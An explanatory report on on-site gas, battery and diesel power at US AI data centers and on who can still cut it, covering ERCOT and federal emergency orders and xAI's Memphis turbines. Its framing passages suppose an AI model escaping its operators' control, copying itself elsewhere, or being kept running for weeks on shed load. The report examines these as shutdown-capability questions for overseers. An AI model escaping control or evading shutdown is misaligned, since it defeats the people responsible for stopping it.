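# On-site power at AI data centers and who can still cut it

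## How an AI data center gets its power, and where that power can be cut

An AI data center is a building or campus full of servers that train and run artificial intelligence models. The largest draw hundreds of megawatts (MW), and several planned campuses would draw more than a gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. Until recently, nearly all of that electricity came from the public grid, through a utility that could switch the customer off. Since 2024, and mostly since the start of 2025, developers in the United States have been adding their own gas turbines, gas engines, fuel cells and batteries on site. The industry calls this behind-the-meter power because it is on the customer's side of the meter that measures what the site takes from the grid.

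A data center with its own generators may keep running after the utility disconnects it. Someone outside the site might still want to shut it down for several reasons. An AI model might escape its operators' control and keep running on their machines. Someone might be using the site's computers for a cyberattack, with or without the owner's knowledge. Or the facility itself might be unlawful, for instance because it has no permit or is defying a regulator. People disagree about whether cutting the power would do much to stop a capable model, which might already have copied itself elsewhere, but all of these cases raise the question of who could cut it and under what law.

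### From the source to the chip

Grid electricity reaches a large campus over high-voltage lines that end at a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Circuit breakers there (heavy switches that can interrupt a large current) let the utility disconnect the campus, usually from a control room many miles away. The meter is at about the same point. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), places the substations, pylons and public power plants in front of the meter, and the site's switchgear, batteries and generators behind it.

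An on-site plant connects to the power path on the customer's side. Gas arrives by pipeline, through valves that the pipeline company controls, and feeds turbines, engines or fuel cells. Each unit has its own controls and its own breaker, and the plant's operators, who may not work for the data center, can use either to shut the unit down. Holbrook and colleagues describe a new class of supplier, including VoltaGrid, that sells electricity under long contracts with guaranteed uptime.

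The supplies meet at the main switchgear, a bank of breakers that connects incoming sources to outgoing circuits. Cables run from there to each building, where more transformers lower the voltage to a few hundred volts. Most designs then have an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of batteries that keeps the computers running for seconds or minutes until another source takes over. Distribution panels then feed the racks, each server's power supply converts alternating current to direct current, and regulators beside the chip reduce the voltage to roughly one volt.

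People on site can open a breaker at any of these stages. Many buildings also have an emergency power-off control that disconnects the equipment at once. It is meant for fires and electrical accidents, and somebody normally has to be in the building to press it. The operator's staff can also shut the servers down in software, often from another city. Outsiders normally control only two points, the utility's breaker and the valve on the gas supply. They could also stop the trucks that deliver diesel for the backup generators, but the tanks would already hold fuel.

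The computers keep running until every power source stops, because designers build the sources to replace one another. If the utility opens its breaker at an ordinary grid-supplied site, the UPS picks up the load immediately, the backup generators (usually diesel) start, and the servers run without interruption. The equipment responds to a deliberate cut as it would to a fallen power line, because its sensors detect only the loss of voltage.

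The same thing happens at data centers with on-site plants. In July 2026, a fairly small off-grid data center in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours but kept its power by switching to diesel generators, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026).

Developers also install large batteries, mainly to absorb the fast swings in demand that AI training causes, but some of these batteries store a good deal of energy. *Bypassing the Grid*, a June 2026 report by Michael Thomas of the market research firm Cleanview, lists 176 battery containers for a plant that the energy company Williams is building for Meta in Ohio. Together the containers can deliver 339 MW for two hours (678 MWh), alongside 350 MW of gas generation.

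Not every site has all of this. Microsoft has left out on-site generation and UPS for the AI processors at one new campus because it considers the local grid dependable enough, and Holbrook and colleagues see a wider trend toward less redundancy. At such a site, opening the utility's breaker would be enough to stop those processors. At most other sites it would not, and even losing a large part of the power would not shut the site down, because operators can choose which halls to switch off and keep the rest running.

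### Direct cuts and shutdown orders

An outside shutdown is any shutdown started by someone who does not work for the site, and it can take two forms. In a direct cut, someone outside stops a supply with a switch or valve they control. A shutdown order is a legal command that people at the site, or the operator's remote staff, must carry out.

A direct cut requires no cooperation from the site and takes effect as soon as the switch opens, but it stops only the power that flows through that switch. An order to shut off power can cover every supply, including diesel generators and batteries, but it works only if someone obeys it and the law authorizes the person issuing it. If the operator refuses, courts and police have to handle the dispute while the relevant switches remain on the site.

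According to Thomas, a Texas law of June 2025, SB6, allows the grid operator ERCOT to disconnect customers larger than 75 MW when the grid is under stress. Thomas calls it a "kill switch" law and suggests that it may have encouraged developers to build their own generation. The nickname overstates what the law can do at a site with its own power plant, because disconnecting the site from the grid removes only one of its several power supplies.

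ERCOT has also attached conditions to arrangements in which an existing power plant supplies a data center directly. In one arrangement, which the state's utility commission approved in May 2026, a 1,099 MW gas plant supplies a 760 MW data center in Freestone County. Holbrook and colleagues report that in the two arrangements approved by that month, the data center must reduce its consumption or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of an ERCOT instruction, and the plant must return its full output to the grid. This resembles curtailment, in which a customer takes less power from the grid on the grid operator's instruction. ERCOT wants the power for other customers, so a data center can comply while running at full capacity on diesel generators.

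### Four arrangements

Developers and journalists use "behind-the-meter", "off-grid", "islanded" and "microgrid" almost interchangeably, but the terms mean different things. A microgrid is a group of generators, batteries and loads that operators control as one unit, with or without the grid. A grid-connected site is in island mode when it temporarily disconnects from the grid and runs on its own generation. An off-grid site has no working grid connection.

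Holbrook and colleagues sort sites by their connection instead, into four arrangements:

- **Grid-supplied:** the grid feeds the data center, and on-site generation is backup only.
- **Grid-parallel:** the grid and a local plant can both feed the data center.
- **Export-only:** the local plant feeds the data center and may sell its surplus to the grid, but the site may not import power to serve its computers.
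- **Off-grid:** the local plant feeds the data center alone.

The grid-parallel group is broad, so they divide it using three illustrative cases, each for a 1,000 MW data center. The table compares those three with the other arrangements at the same size and does not count backup generators or batteries.

| Arrangement | Local generation | Import limit | Left after losing the grid | Left after losing the local plant |
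|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-supplied | Backup only | 1,000 MW | None | Not applicable |
| Grid-parallel, grid-led | 250 MW | 1,000 MW | 250 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Grid-parallel, plant-led, full import | 1,200 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Grid-parallel, plant-led, limited import | 1,200 MW | 250 MW | 1,000 MW | 250 MW |
| Export-only | 1,000 MW or more | No imports | 1,000 MW | None |
| Off-grid | 1,000 MW or more | No connection | Not applicable | None |

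In the grid-led case, opening the utility's breaker cuts off three quarters of the power, and the operator must find 750 MW of backup or switch off that much load. In both plant-led cases, the computers still have all the power they need after the breaker opens. The plant-led site with a full-sized connection is the hardest of the six to cut off from outside, because either supply can carry the whole load. The utility and the gas company would both have to act, whereas an off-grid site has one fewer supply to stop, and the plant-led site would still have its backup.

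These figures assume that the local plant keeps running when the site separates from the grid, which it may not. A grid-connected plant relies on the grid for inertia, the spinning mass of many distant generators that resists sudden changes in frequency, and for fault current, the surge that lets a breaker detect a short circuit and open. In island mode, the site has to supply both. A plant with ample rated capacity can therefore still trip when the site loses its grid connection. The site then runs on its UPS and backup generators.

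In the export-only case, the computers never draw power from the grid, but they are still electrically connected to it and exposed to its disturbances if the data center's circuit joins the plant's grid-connected system. When the grid connection opens, the plant can no longer export its surplus and has to reduce output quickly enough to match the data center's demand.

### How much of this exists

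Published totals for on-site power range from 2 GW to more than 115 GW, mostly because analysts count different things.

The research group BloombergNEF counted gas plants at data centers worldwide, using permits, news reports and company announcements. In March 2026 it found 2 GW operating and about 114 GW planned, including about 7.5 GW under construction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). The planned capacity was spread across 115 projects, almost 90% of them in the United States.

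Cleanview first counted 46 sites in the United States, totaling 56 GW, in *Bypassing the Grid* (February 2026). By June, Thomas had counted 59 sites and about 90 GW. Of that, 2 GW was operating at four projects, most of it at the campuses of Elon Musk's company xAI. Another 32 GW had permits, and 53 GW was only announced or in early planning.

In June, Thomas estimated that 1.1 GW was under construction, far below BloombergNEF's figure of 7.5 GW three months earlier. Thomas also gives a broader figure of 7.8 GW, which includes projects where builders are working on any part of the data center, even if no generator has arrived. BloombergNEF may well have used a similar definition, which would help explain the gap.

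The 90 GW figure that Axios cited in July came from Cleanview. Axios also cited a much narrower count from the risk analysis firm Occam Edge, which tracks 12 projects, with 10.6 GW of announced capacity, that use on-site power as their primary supply. This count is useful for assessing outside control because it excludes sites whose generators only supplement the grid.

In September, Holbrook and colleagues at SemiAnalysis reported 75 GW of binding equipment orders for behind-the-meter AI computing, about 20 GW of it from the second quarter of 2026. The total excludes announcements without orders. It is more than twice the capacity that Cleanview had listed in June as permitted, under construction or operating. However, an order can precede a permit, and operators buy spare machines to keep the power on if a few fail. Holbrook and colleagues expect about 3 GW of computing capacity to run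 on behind-the-meter power by the end of 2026. That figure is the power the computers can draw, so it should be lower than the rated output of the generators supplying them.

The most recent numbers are 4.9 GW operating, 15.8 GW under construction and more than 115 GW planned, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), a summary of a November article in MIT Technology Review, which credits the first two to Cleanview. Le Fil IA's *Les centres de données se dotent de leurs propres centrales au gaz* (2026), an automated French digest of the same article, credits all three to Cleanview.

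Cleanview's own announcement is less exact. In *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, Thomas (2026) wrote on October 21 that operating capacity had nearly doubled since the June report and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. Applying those ratios to the June table gives about 4 GW operating and a little over 4 GW under construction. The operating figure is reasonably close to 4.9 GW, but the construction figure is far below 15.8 GW.

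Cleanview's method probably changed. The October post introduced a daily-updated tracker that records the status of every generating unit, so the firm may have recounted its June baseline, or the later figures may include several more weeks of additions. The 15.8 GW figure deserves some caution until Cleanview explains it. Even if it is accurate, operating plants make up about 4% of the total, and operating and half-built plants together make up less than a fifth.

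Cleanview tracks gas plants built to power data centers, whether or not the site also has a grid connection. Its count therefore does not support Newsroom America's headline, which calls all of these plants "off-grid".

### Why developers build them, and what happens when the grid arrives

Developers build their own power plants because the grid cannot connect their data centers soon enough. Thomas reports that a connection in northern Virginia can take seven years. ERCOT had about 226 GW of large customers waiting to connect in November 2025, up from 63 GW at the end of 2024. The utility AEP Ohio signed no new data center agreements between March 2023 and July 2025 while its planners studied some 30 GW of additional demand. Grid contracts also usually carry weaker penalties for delay than contracts for on-site power do, according to Holbrook and colleagues.

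On either of two revenue estimates, a developer who waits several years for a cheaper grid connection loses far more than an on-site power plant would cost. Holbrook and colleagues put the cost of a plant for 1 GW of computers at about $5 billion. Thomas estimates that the same gigawatt earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year, so half a year of revenue would cover the plant. Holbrook and colleagues assume revenue of up to $100 billion a year, which would cover it in 20 days. The estimates differ about tenfold largely because Thomas looks at what a data center earns by renting out its machines, as in the cloud company Nebius's $17.4 billion contract with Microsoft, whereas the $100 billion figure, from SemiAnalysis, is what an AI developer earns by selling access to its models.

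Training can also tolerate a less reliable power supply than a service with live customers, because a training run saves its progress at intervals and can resume after an outage, while the service fails its customers during one.

Many of these plants are meant to power a site until the utility can connect it. Thomas (2026) reported in *Scoop* in August that Amazon plans a 7.65 GW gas plant for a campus in Pecos County, Texas. The campus would start with no link to the state's grid, but the company described it as "designed to transition to grid-connected service". Meta's 366 MW plant in El Paso is to run off-grid for five years. BloombergNEF expects most data centers to end up with grid connections, according to Latitude Media. Some critics doubt that the off-grid boom will happen at all, and the energy investor Jigar Shah told Axios that it was "a flimsy way to deploy AI".

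On-site generators usually stay after the data center is connected to the grid. Some become backup, so the owner doesn't need a fleet of diesel engines. Other developers plan to use the on-site plant as the main supply and the grid as backup, so that the site has power for more of the time. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) warns that plants may keep running for economic reasons long after their owners planned to stop relying on them.

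Until a data center with its own gas plant connects to the grid, closing the gas valve leaves it with only batteries and whatever other backup it keeps. A grid connection gives the site a second supply and gives the utility a breaker it can open. The grid can then carry some or all of the load if the gas stops, and the gas plant can do the same if the utility opens its breaker, as long as the pipeline keeps delivering gas.

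## Virginia, July 2024: data centers that left the grid and kept running

On the evening of July 10, 2024, data centers in Virginia with a combined demand of about 1,500 MW stopped drawing power from the grid in less than 90 seconds. A nearby power line had failed, and in response the data centers' own equipment, not a utility, switched them to batteries and backup generators. Most of the load stayed on that backup power for hours.

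The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, reconstructed the event in its *Incident Review*, published in January 2025. NERC did not name the location, but PJM, which operates the grid in all or parts of 13 states and Washington, D.C., says it happened in Dominion Energy's territory.

### Six dips in 82 seconds

At about 7:00 p.m., a lightning arrester, a device that protects a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Breakers at both ends opened to isolate the line. Many faults on overhead lines are temporary (a branch touches the wire and falls away), so utilities program the breakers to close again after a moment in case the fault has cleared. This fault was permanent. The breakers at each end closed again three times, mostly at different moments, and fed the short circuit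 each time. Including the original failure, there were six faults in 82 seconds.

Each fault reduced the voltage in the surrounding area to between 25% and 40% of normal for 42 to 66 milliseconds. The six dips together lasted about a third of a second. NERC found that the utility's equipment had cleared every fault properly and had disconnected none of the missing load. All of that load came from data centers, and the customers' own protection systems had disconnected it.

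The grid withstood the loss of so much demand, which raised its frequency from 60 to 60.047 hertz. The frequency took about four minutes to settle. Voltage also rose, reaching 7% above nominal before operators brought it down by switching off some capacitor banks, which hold voltage up.

### Why the load stayed on backup

A battery UPS normally handles a dip this short by itself, taking over when the voltage falls and returning the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Some sites instead use a diesel rotary UPS, in which a flywheel keeps a generator turning while a clutch connects a diesel engine. Staff usually have to switch a rotary system back to the grid by hand.

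Neither design explains most of what happened in Virginia. NERC's investigators learned from the data centers' owners about another control, which counts voltage dips. If it counts a set number of dips within a set time, typically three within one minute, it transfers the load to the backup system, where the load stays until someone manually reconnects it to the grid. Presumably the designers reasoned that a grid with three dips in a minute might be about to fail.

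About 1,260 MW of load dropped off the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first. It stayed off for hours, although the grid was working normally again within minutes. In a later presentation, NERC (2025) called the counting logic "3 strikes you're out".

NERC mentions no servers going down, so the transfer probably looked like a success from inside the buildings. Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, says in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that "a transfer to battery costs nothing and a dropped rack costs everything." The people who choose these settings therefore have little reason to make them more tolerant.

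PJM recorded another loss of about 1,500 MW of demand in February 2025. The largest in its history came on July 22, 2026, again after a single line fault in northern Virginia. First, 2,970 MW of load switched to backup power. The sudden drop in demand disturbed the voltage, and another 1,099 MW switched. PJM put the total drop at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two, perhaps because some load had already returned. Operators rebalanced supply and demand within nine minutes.

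### What a deliberate cut would do

If Dominion had opened its breakers on purpose, the same backup systems would have started, because the voltage would have dropped to zero and stayed there. The utility could have kept the sites off the grid by leaving the breakers open, but it could not have switched off their batteries and generators. That would have taken a shutdown order.

The second wave in July 2026 raises a separate problem with cutting off a very large campus. Disconnecting hundreds of megawatts of load at once changes the voltage for neighboring customers, and their equipment may disconnect too. E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* describes the fear of a cascade that eventually takes power plants offline. A utility acting on a government's request would want the grid operator to prepare for the drop first, unless the request was too urgent to wait.

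Regulators are now trying to keep data centers connected through short dips. Texas requirements took effect on August 1, 2026, according to Savalia, who also wants operators to retire the counting schemes. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has told NERC to submit a first set of standards for computing loads by December 31, 2026, though PJM does not expect the part on riding through dips until 2027. These rules should make accidental disconnections rarer, but they will not change what data centers do in a lasting outage, because nobody proposes that they shut down when the grid fails.

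### How long 100 MW of backup lasts

If a site's computers and cooling draw a total of 100 MW and its UPS can carry that load for five minutes, the batteries hold about 8 MWh of usable energy (100 MW for a twelfth of an hour). NERC says UPS batteries last long enough to start a backup generator but doesn't give a time; five minutes is comfortably more than a generator needs to start. Some AI campuses have much larger batteries that last for hours.

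Two days of generation at full load comes to 4,800 MWh. At 0.07 gallons of diesel per kilowatt-hour, the engines burn 336,000 gallons. That rate is realistic because a gallon of diesel contains roughly 40 kWh of heat, and the engines would be turning about 35% of it into electricity, which is ordinary for large diesel generators. The two-day assumption is weaker, since owners choose their own tank sizes. A site with 12 hours of fuel would hold 84,000 gallons, and one with four days would hold 672,000.

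The operator can also make the fuel last longer by switching off part of the site. The table is based on 336,000 gallons in the tanks and engines that are equally efficient at every load. The efficiency assumption is roughly right if the operator shuts down the generators it no longer needs.

| Load kept running | Diesel burned per hour | Time until the tanks are empty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 7,000 gallons | 2 days |
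| 50 MW | 3,500 gallons | 4 days |
| 10 MW | 700 gallons | 20 days |

The bottom row matters most if the cut is meant to stop a particular AI model. Running a trained model can take far less power than a whole campus draws, so someone determined to keep it going could shut down nine tenths of the site and run the model for almost three weeks.

With regular refueling, the generators could run the whole site for as long as the engines held up. At full load they burn about one large tank truck of diesel every hour, so the site would need around two dozen trucks a day. At 10 MW, it would need two or three a day.

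Air pollution rules also limit how long backup engines may run, but the stored fuel would run out long before an operator reached the limit. Inside Climate News' *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators* reports that the dirtier class of generator, which lacks pollution controls, may run only in emergencies and for no more than 500 hours, or about three weeks. Running at 100 MW for that long would take 3.5 million gallons of fuel, ten times the two-day supply. An operator that exceeded the limit would face a penalty, but the penalty would not stop the engines.

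### When the grid operator wants the generators to start

A data center can satisfy many of a grid operator's instructions by switching to diesel generators, because the operator only wants to free up electricity for other customers.

Texas has the most developed rules. Under SB6, the 2025 law that lets ERCOT disconnect large customers during grid emergencies, a company needs permission to put a new data center beside an existing power plant with both behind one meter, which the state calls a net metering arrangement. The requirement covers plants registered as stand-alone generators on September 1, 2025, according to the statute's text in Counsel Stack's *Co-Location of Large Load Customer with Existing Generation Resource*. The implementing rule, published in the Texas Register (2026) in April, gives ERCOT 120 days to study a proposal and the Public Utility Commission another 60 days to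 approve it, reject it or attach conditions.

In Freestone County, the developer CyrusOne's data center would take its power from a gas plant owned by Calpine, Latitude Media reports. Under the conditions, ERCOT can call for the plant's full output with 30 minutes' notice, and the data center must then use less power or switch to backup.

That cuts off the data center's main supply without anyone going to the site, but it works only if both companies act. If CyrusOne chose backup power and ran all 760 MW on diesel, it would burn about 53,000 gallons an hour.

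A later case has stricter wording. On July 23, 2026, the commission approved a 260 MW AI data center beside a wind farm of about the same size. Construction Dive reports that the data center must be able to curtail its full load within 30 minutes in a grid emergency, "with physical breaker disconnection if necessary". The developer, which White & Case identifies as Crusoe, had already planned another data center there. It argued that the second should not have the same obligation as the first because together they would draw about 525 MW, twice what the wind farm can produce, but the commission disagreed.

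Opening this breaker would be harder to ignore than an instruction, but it would disconnect the data center only from the grid and the wind farm. Any backup generators connected on the data center's side could keep running.

ERCOT has also been developing software to send these instructions. In a June 2026 presentation, ERCOT (2026) planned to start with data centers in net metering arrangements and later add large customers whose backup generators can cover at least 50% of their load, so that it could curtail them before blacking out anyone else. One version of the Texas Legislature's SB6 would have required such customers to disclose their backup generators to the utility, which would pass the information to ERCOT. That list would at least show someone planning a full shutdown how much would still be running after the grid supply stopped.

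### The emergency orders of January 2026

In January 2026, as severe cold from Winter Storm Fern threatened power supplies across much of the country, the federal government went further and ordered backup generators to run. On January 22, Energy Secretary Chris Wright offered grid operators emergency authority over backup generators at data centers and other large sites. Two days later, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, asked in its *Request for Emergency Order Under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act* (2026) for authority to direct customers to use their generators "instead of grid power". Wright signed the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01* at 7:34 that evening. PJM and Duke Energy received similar orders on January 26.

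The Texas order covers auxiliary and standby generators, directly connected generation and batteries, "whether synchronized or not to the bulk power system". A generator that is not synchronized never feeds the public grid, so the secretary was claiming authority over equipment entirely on the customer's side of the meter. The order "requires the operation" of these generators when the grid operator calls for them, either as a last resort before utilities black out customers or during those blackouts. Hospitals, 911 call centers, water treatment plants and similar sites are exempt.

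The data centers would have had to carry out the order themselves. ERCOT's *Notice of U.S. Department of Energy Section 202(c) Order Affecting Certain Customers* (2026) said that ERCOT would email each affected customer, who then had to switch promptly to backup power. ERCOT did not intend the local utility to act, even if a customer ignored the email. A customer that had signed up could still lose grid power in an ordinary round of blackouts, but nobody outside the data center would start its generators.

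In PJM's territory, the call would go from PJM to the companies that own the transmission lines, then to the local utilities, which would contact the data centers through their usual account representatives. PJM's *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026) also required a data center on backup to coordinate its return to the grid with the transmission owner. PJM did not expect to use the procedure that week. Its spokesman told Utility Dive that it was "still working out who has backup generation", how quickly the sites could switch to it and how they were connected.

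Analysts at the research firm Capstone told clients that grid operators had no mechanism for dispatching these generators and called the orders "a political tactic". They thought only about 9 GW of backup might be available nationally, compared with Wright's figure of more than 35 GW. The criticism is fair for January, since an operator can hardly dispatch generators without knowing where they are. It is less convincing as a judgment on the legal power itself, which the Department of Energy has kept using. The department issued further backup orders for PJM in May and June. Its *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Due to Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026) announces another, issued on September 17.

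PJM told the department that it might carry out the June order more forcefully, by asking utilities to disconnect customers from grid power, where the law allowed, to help bring their backup generators online, according to The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026). This would rely on the same switch to backup power that had surprised PJM's operators in Virginia.

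The orders also lifted one of the few outside limits on how long those generators could run. Emergency engines may normally run for only 50 hours outside emergencies. The Department of Energy's *Order Granting Rehearing* (2026), issued on February 4, cites the Environmental Protection Agency's position that hours run under these emergency orders would not count toward the 50, and that no limit would apply while the emergency lasted.

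### Whether the same power could switch a generator off

The January orders show that a federal official can claim authority over a data center's own generators and issue a binding order within a day. Using section 202(c) to stop those generators would be much harder to justify, and no court appears to have considered that use.

The statute lets the secretary require "such generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy" as will best meet an emergency. All four terms describe producing or moving electricity. Qualifying emergencies include sudden rises in demand and shortages of electricity. The January order also lists "other causes," which leaves some room for argument, but an AI model that has escaped its operators' control is not obviously an electricity emergency. Even in a real shortage, stopping a backup generator would give the grid no extra power, and would worsen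 the shortage if the data center went back to drawing from the grid.

Section 202(c)(3) protects companies from environmental liability for "any omission or action" needed to comply with an order. A lawyer might cite this wording to argue that the secretary can order a shutdown, since Congress evidently expected that complying might sometimes mean not doing something. But the clause covers the liability of companies that obey an order and does not expand what the secretary may require.

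The word "delivery" is a better basis for an order. During a shortage, the secretary could plausibly order a power plant to send the grid the electricity it would otherwise supply to the data center next door, much as ERCOT can in Freestone County. The data center would lose its main supply, and its backup generators would start.

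## xAI's gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Elon Musk's xAI has two large AI data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Both started up on gas turbines and other generators it brought in instead of waiting for the grid. Residents, civil rights groups and environmental lawyers have since tried to stop the turbines through air pollution law, but no court appears to have ordered one switched off. In July 2026, xAI agreed with Mississippi's regulator to remove 69 temporary turbines by 2027, though it is also building a permanent gas plant. SpaceX has absorbed xAI, which now also uses the name SpaceXAI.

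### Where the power comes from

VoltaGrid supplied the first mobile gas generators, which arrived in June 2024. Thomas reports that the first group of AI chips was running by early September, about four months after work on the site began. xAI later added dozens of trailer-mounted turbines. One common model, the TM2500, produces 35 MW, and its manufacturer, GE Vernova, says it can install one in 14 days.

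Colossus 1, in a former Electrolux factory, then moved toward grid power. In November 2024 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, approved a plan for the city's own utility to supply the site with another 150 MW, according to West Kentucky Star's *TVA board meets in Murray*. Holbrook and colleagues describe the site's turbines as a bridge to the grid connection.

Colossus 2 began operating in January 2026. Its computers are in Memphis, a few hundred meters north of the Mississippi border, and its power plant is across the border in the suburb of Southaven. An xAI affiliate bought the Southaven site, a former Duke Energy property, in July 2025. As Holbrook and colleagues point out, putting the plant there moved the air permit out of Shelby County, Tennessee, which had permitted the turbines at Colossus 1. It also divided legal authority over the campus, since Mississippi's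 regulators can act against the turbines but the servers are in Tennessee.

Thomas counted 1,498 MW of turbines operating across the two campuses by mid-2026. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that satellite images showed nearly 60 turbines and foundations for many more.

Until late November 2026, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, the city utility, provided less than 160 MW of grid power to both campuses, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). That was under 10% of the combined capacity of the grid supply and the turbines.

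On November 29, Musk announced that the company was connecting Colossus 2 to TVA's network at 500 kilovolts, for "almost a gigawatt of additional power". TVA publicly welcomed the company as a customer, and The Nashville Focal's *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported on December 1 that power was flowing. But neither TVA nor the company has said how much power the campus may draw. Voltgrid News could document only one approval, from August 20, for "more than 100 MW".

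If Musk's figure is right, the grid can now provide up to about 44% of the two campuses' combined capacity. If the grid can provide only 100 MW, the share is about 15%. Both percentages depend on every turbine Thomas counted still being there. They are based on what each source can deliver, which may differ a good deal from what the computers use.

The permanent plant in Southaven, which Nashville Scene described in August as under construction, will have a capacity of 1.2 GW. With a gigawatt of grid power as well, Colossus 2 would run mainly on its own plant and have a full-sized grid connection, making it the hardest kind of site to cut off from outside. The Nashville Focal reports that it also has diesel generators and many batteries.

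xAI owns the Southaven plant as well as the data center, through a subsidiary called MZX Tech. At sites where a separate power company runs the generators, a government could at least try ordering that company to stop. In Southaven the order would go to the same corporate group that wants the computers to keep running.

### Load swings and what the batteries can carry

Thousands of chips training one AI model calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so their power draw rises and falls together. Holbrook and colleagues report that the load at Colossus 1 jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second.

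These jumps damage gas turbines. The turbine and its generator share a shaft, and a sudden increase in electrical load brakes the generator end while the turbine end keeps pushing, which twists the shaft slightly. If the jumps come at close to the rate at which the shaft naturally twists back and forth, the twisting builds up and the metal wears out early. The turbine cannot adjust its fuel quickly enough to prevent this.

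xAI responded by installing a first phase of 150 MW of Tesla Megapacks, batteries the size of shipping containers. They supply power within milliseconds when the load jumps and absorb it when the load falls, so the turbines can run at a nearly constant output. Steadier running also limits pollution. The low-emission burners in modern turbines work properly only above about half of full output, or 35% with upgrades, and below that level nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide rise sharply.

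Smoothing the load takes very little energy. A 20 MW swing lasting a tenth of a second amounts to roughly half a kilowatt-hour. But large batteries come with hours of storage. Thomas's figures for the Megapacks at one of Meta's plants in Ohio work out to 3.85 MWh and 1.93 MW per container. At that ratio, xAI's first 150 MW of batteries would hold 300 MWh, enough for two hours at full output.

The company has added many more since. Thomas puts the total at 324 MW by May 2025, and Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* counted 720 Megapacks in a satellite image from July 2026. The table applies the Ohio ratio to all three figures and assumes the batteries start fully charged.

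| Batteries | Maximum output | Stored energy | Time carrying 100 MW | Time carrying 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | 150 MW | 300 MWh | 3 hours | Not enough output |
| May 2025 | 324 MW | 648 MWh | 6.5 hours | Not enough output |
| July 2026 (720 containers) | 1,387 MW | 2,774 MWh | 28 hours | 2.8 hours |

The last row is the least certain. Neither Tesla nor the company has confirmed the count or published the specifications, according to Novaknown's *AI’s Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026). The real times would probably be shorter, because a battery that smooths the load has to stay partly empty so it can also absorb power.

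Running a site on batteries alone is also riskier because ordinary breakers may miss a short circuit. Batteries supply only about 1.2 to 2 times their rated current to a short circuit, compared with five to ten times for an engine or turbine. This risk would not by itself turn the computers off.

Novaknown suggests that the campus could use the batteries to disconnect from the grid for four hours when TVA calls for curtailment. Over that time, 2,774 MWh would supply about 690 MW, enough to keep much of the campus computing.

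### How an air permit can stop a power plant

Cutting off a plant's gas or grid power requires control of a valve or a breaker, but people without that control can use air pollution law to challenge the plant's right to run.

US regulators base a plant's permit requirements on its potential to emit, the tons of each pollutant it would release if it ran at full output all year. Holbrook and colleagues explain that the pollutants that matter most for gas plants are nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and carbon monoxide. A simple turbine plant that could emit more than 250 tons a year of either needs a construction permit under the full federal review, known as Prevention of Significant Deterioration. The owner must install the best available pollution controls, model the effect on local air and allow at least 30 days for public comment. Regulators have a year to decide once the application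 is complete. Smaller plants get a simpler construction permit. The thresholds are lower where the air already fails federal standards.

A plant with the potential to emit 100 tons also needs an operating permit, which lasts five years. The owner applies within 12 months of starting the plant, so regulators get another chance to object after the machines are running, as New York did when it tried to close the Greenidge bitcoin power plant.

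The Southaven turbines appear to be far above these thresholds. The NAACP, the civil rights organization suing xAI, estimates that the 27 turbines on site by the end of 2025 could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the 250-ton threshold. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports a later allegation of more than 5,000 tons. Both figures come from the plaintiffs, but the plant would exceed the threshold even if the lower one were six times too high.

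xAI installed the turbines without a permit because Mississippi had told it that it did not need one. In July 2025 the state's environmental regulator classed them as mobile, since each sat on a trailer, and as temporary, since each would stay for less than 12 months, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*.

Federal rules contain a similar exemption for portable engines that stay at a site for less than 12 months, but Holbrook and colleagues say it covers only piston engines. Turbines that burn at least 10 million British thermal units of fuel an hour fall under a federal emission standard, as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed in January 2026. That threshold is about 3 MW of heat, or roughly 1 MW of electricity, and the Southaven turbines average about 18 MW each.

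A plant without a required permit is unlawful, but its turbines keep running until someone enforces the law. Regulators outside the United States have faced the same problem. Alberta, for example, issued orders against a bitcoin mine with its own gas generators.

### The attempts to stop the turbines

The first dispute was over Colossus 1, near Boxtown, a historically Black community in south Memphis. Its turbines ran for a time without a permit. After Shelby County issued one, the NAACP, the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) and the environmental law group Earthjustice brought an administrative appeal, according to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an unsigned guide to the case documents. The appeal does not seem to have removed the turbines, since Thomas listed some at Colossus 1 as still operating in mid-2026. Grid power did more than the appeal to reduce the site's dependence on them.

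Mississippi approved more turbines instead of stopping the ones already there. On March 10, 2026, its Permit Board voted unanimously for a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines. The NAACP (2026) called the decision reckless and accused the state of ignoring residents' concerns. Voltgrid News reports that the state has since upheld the permit.

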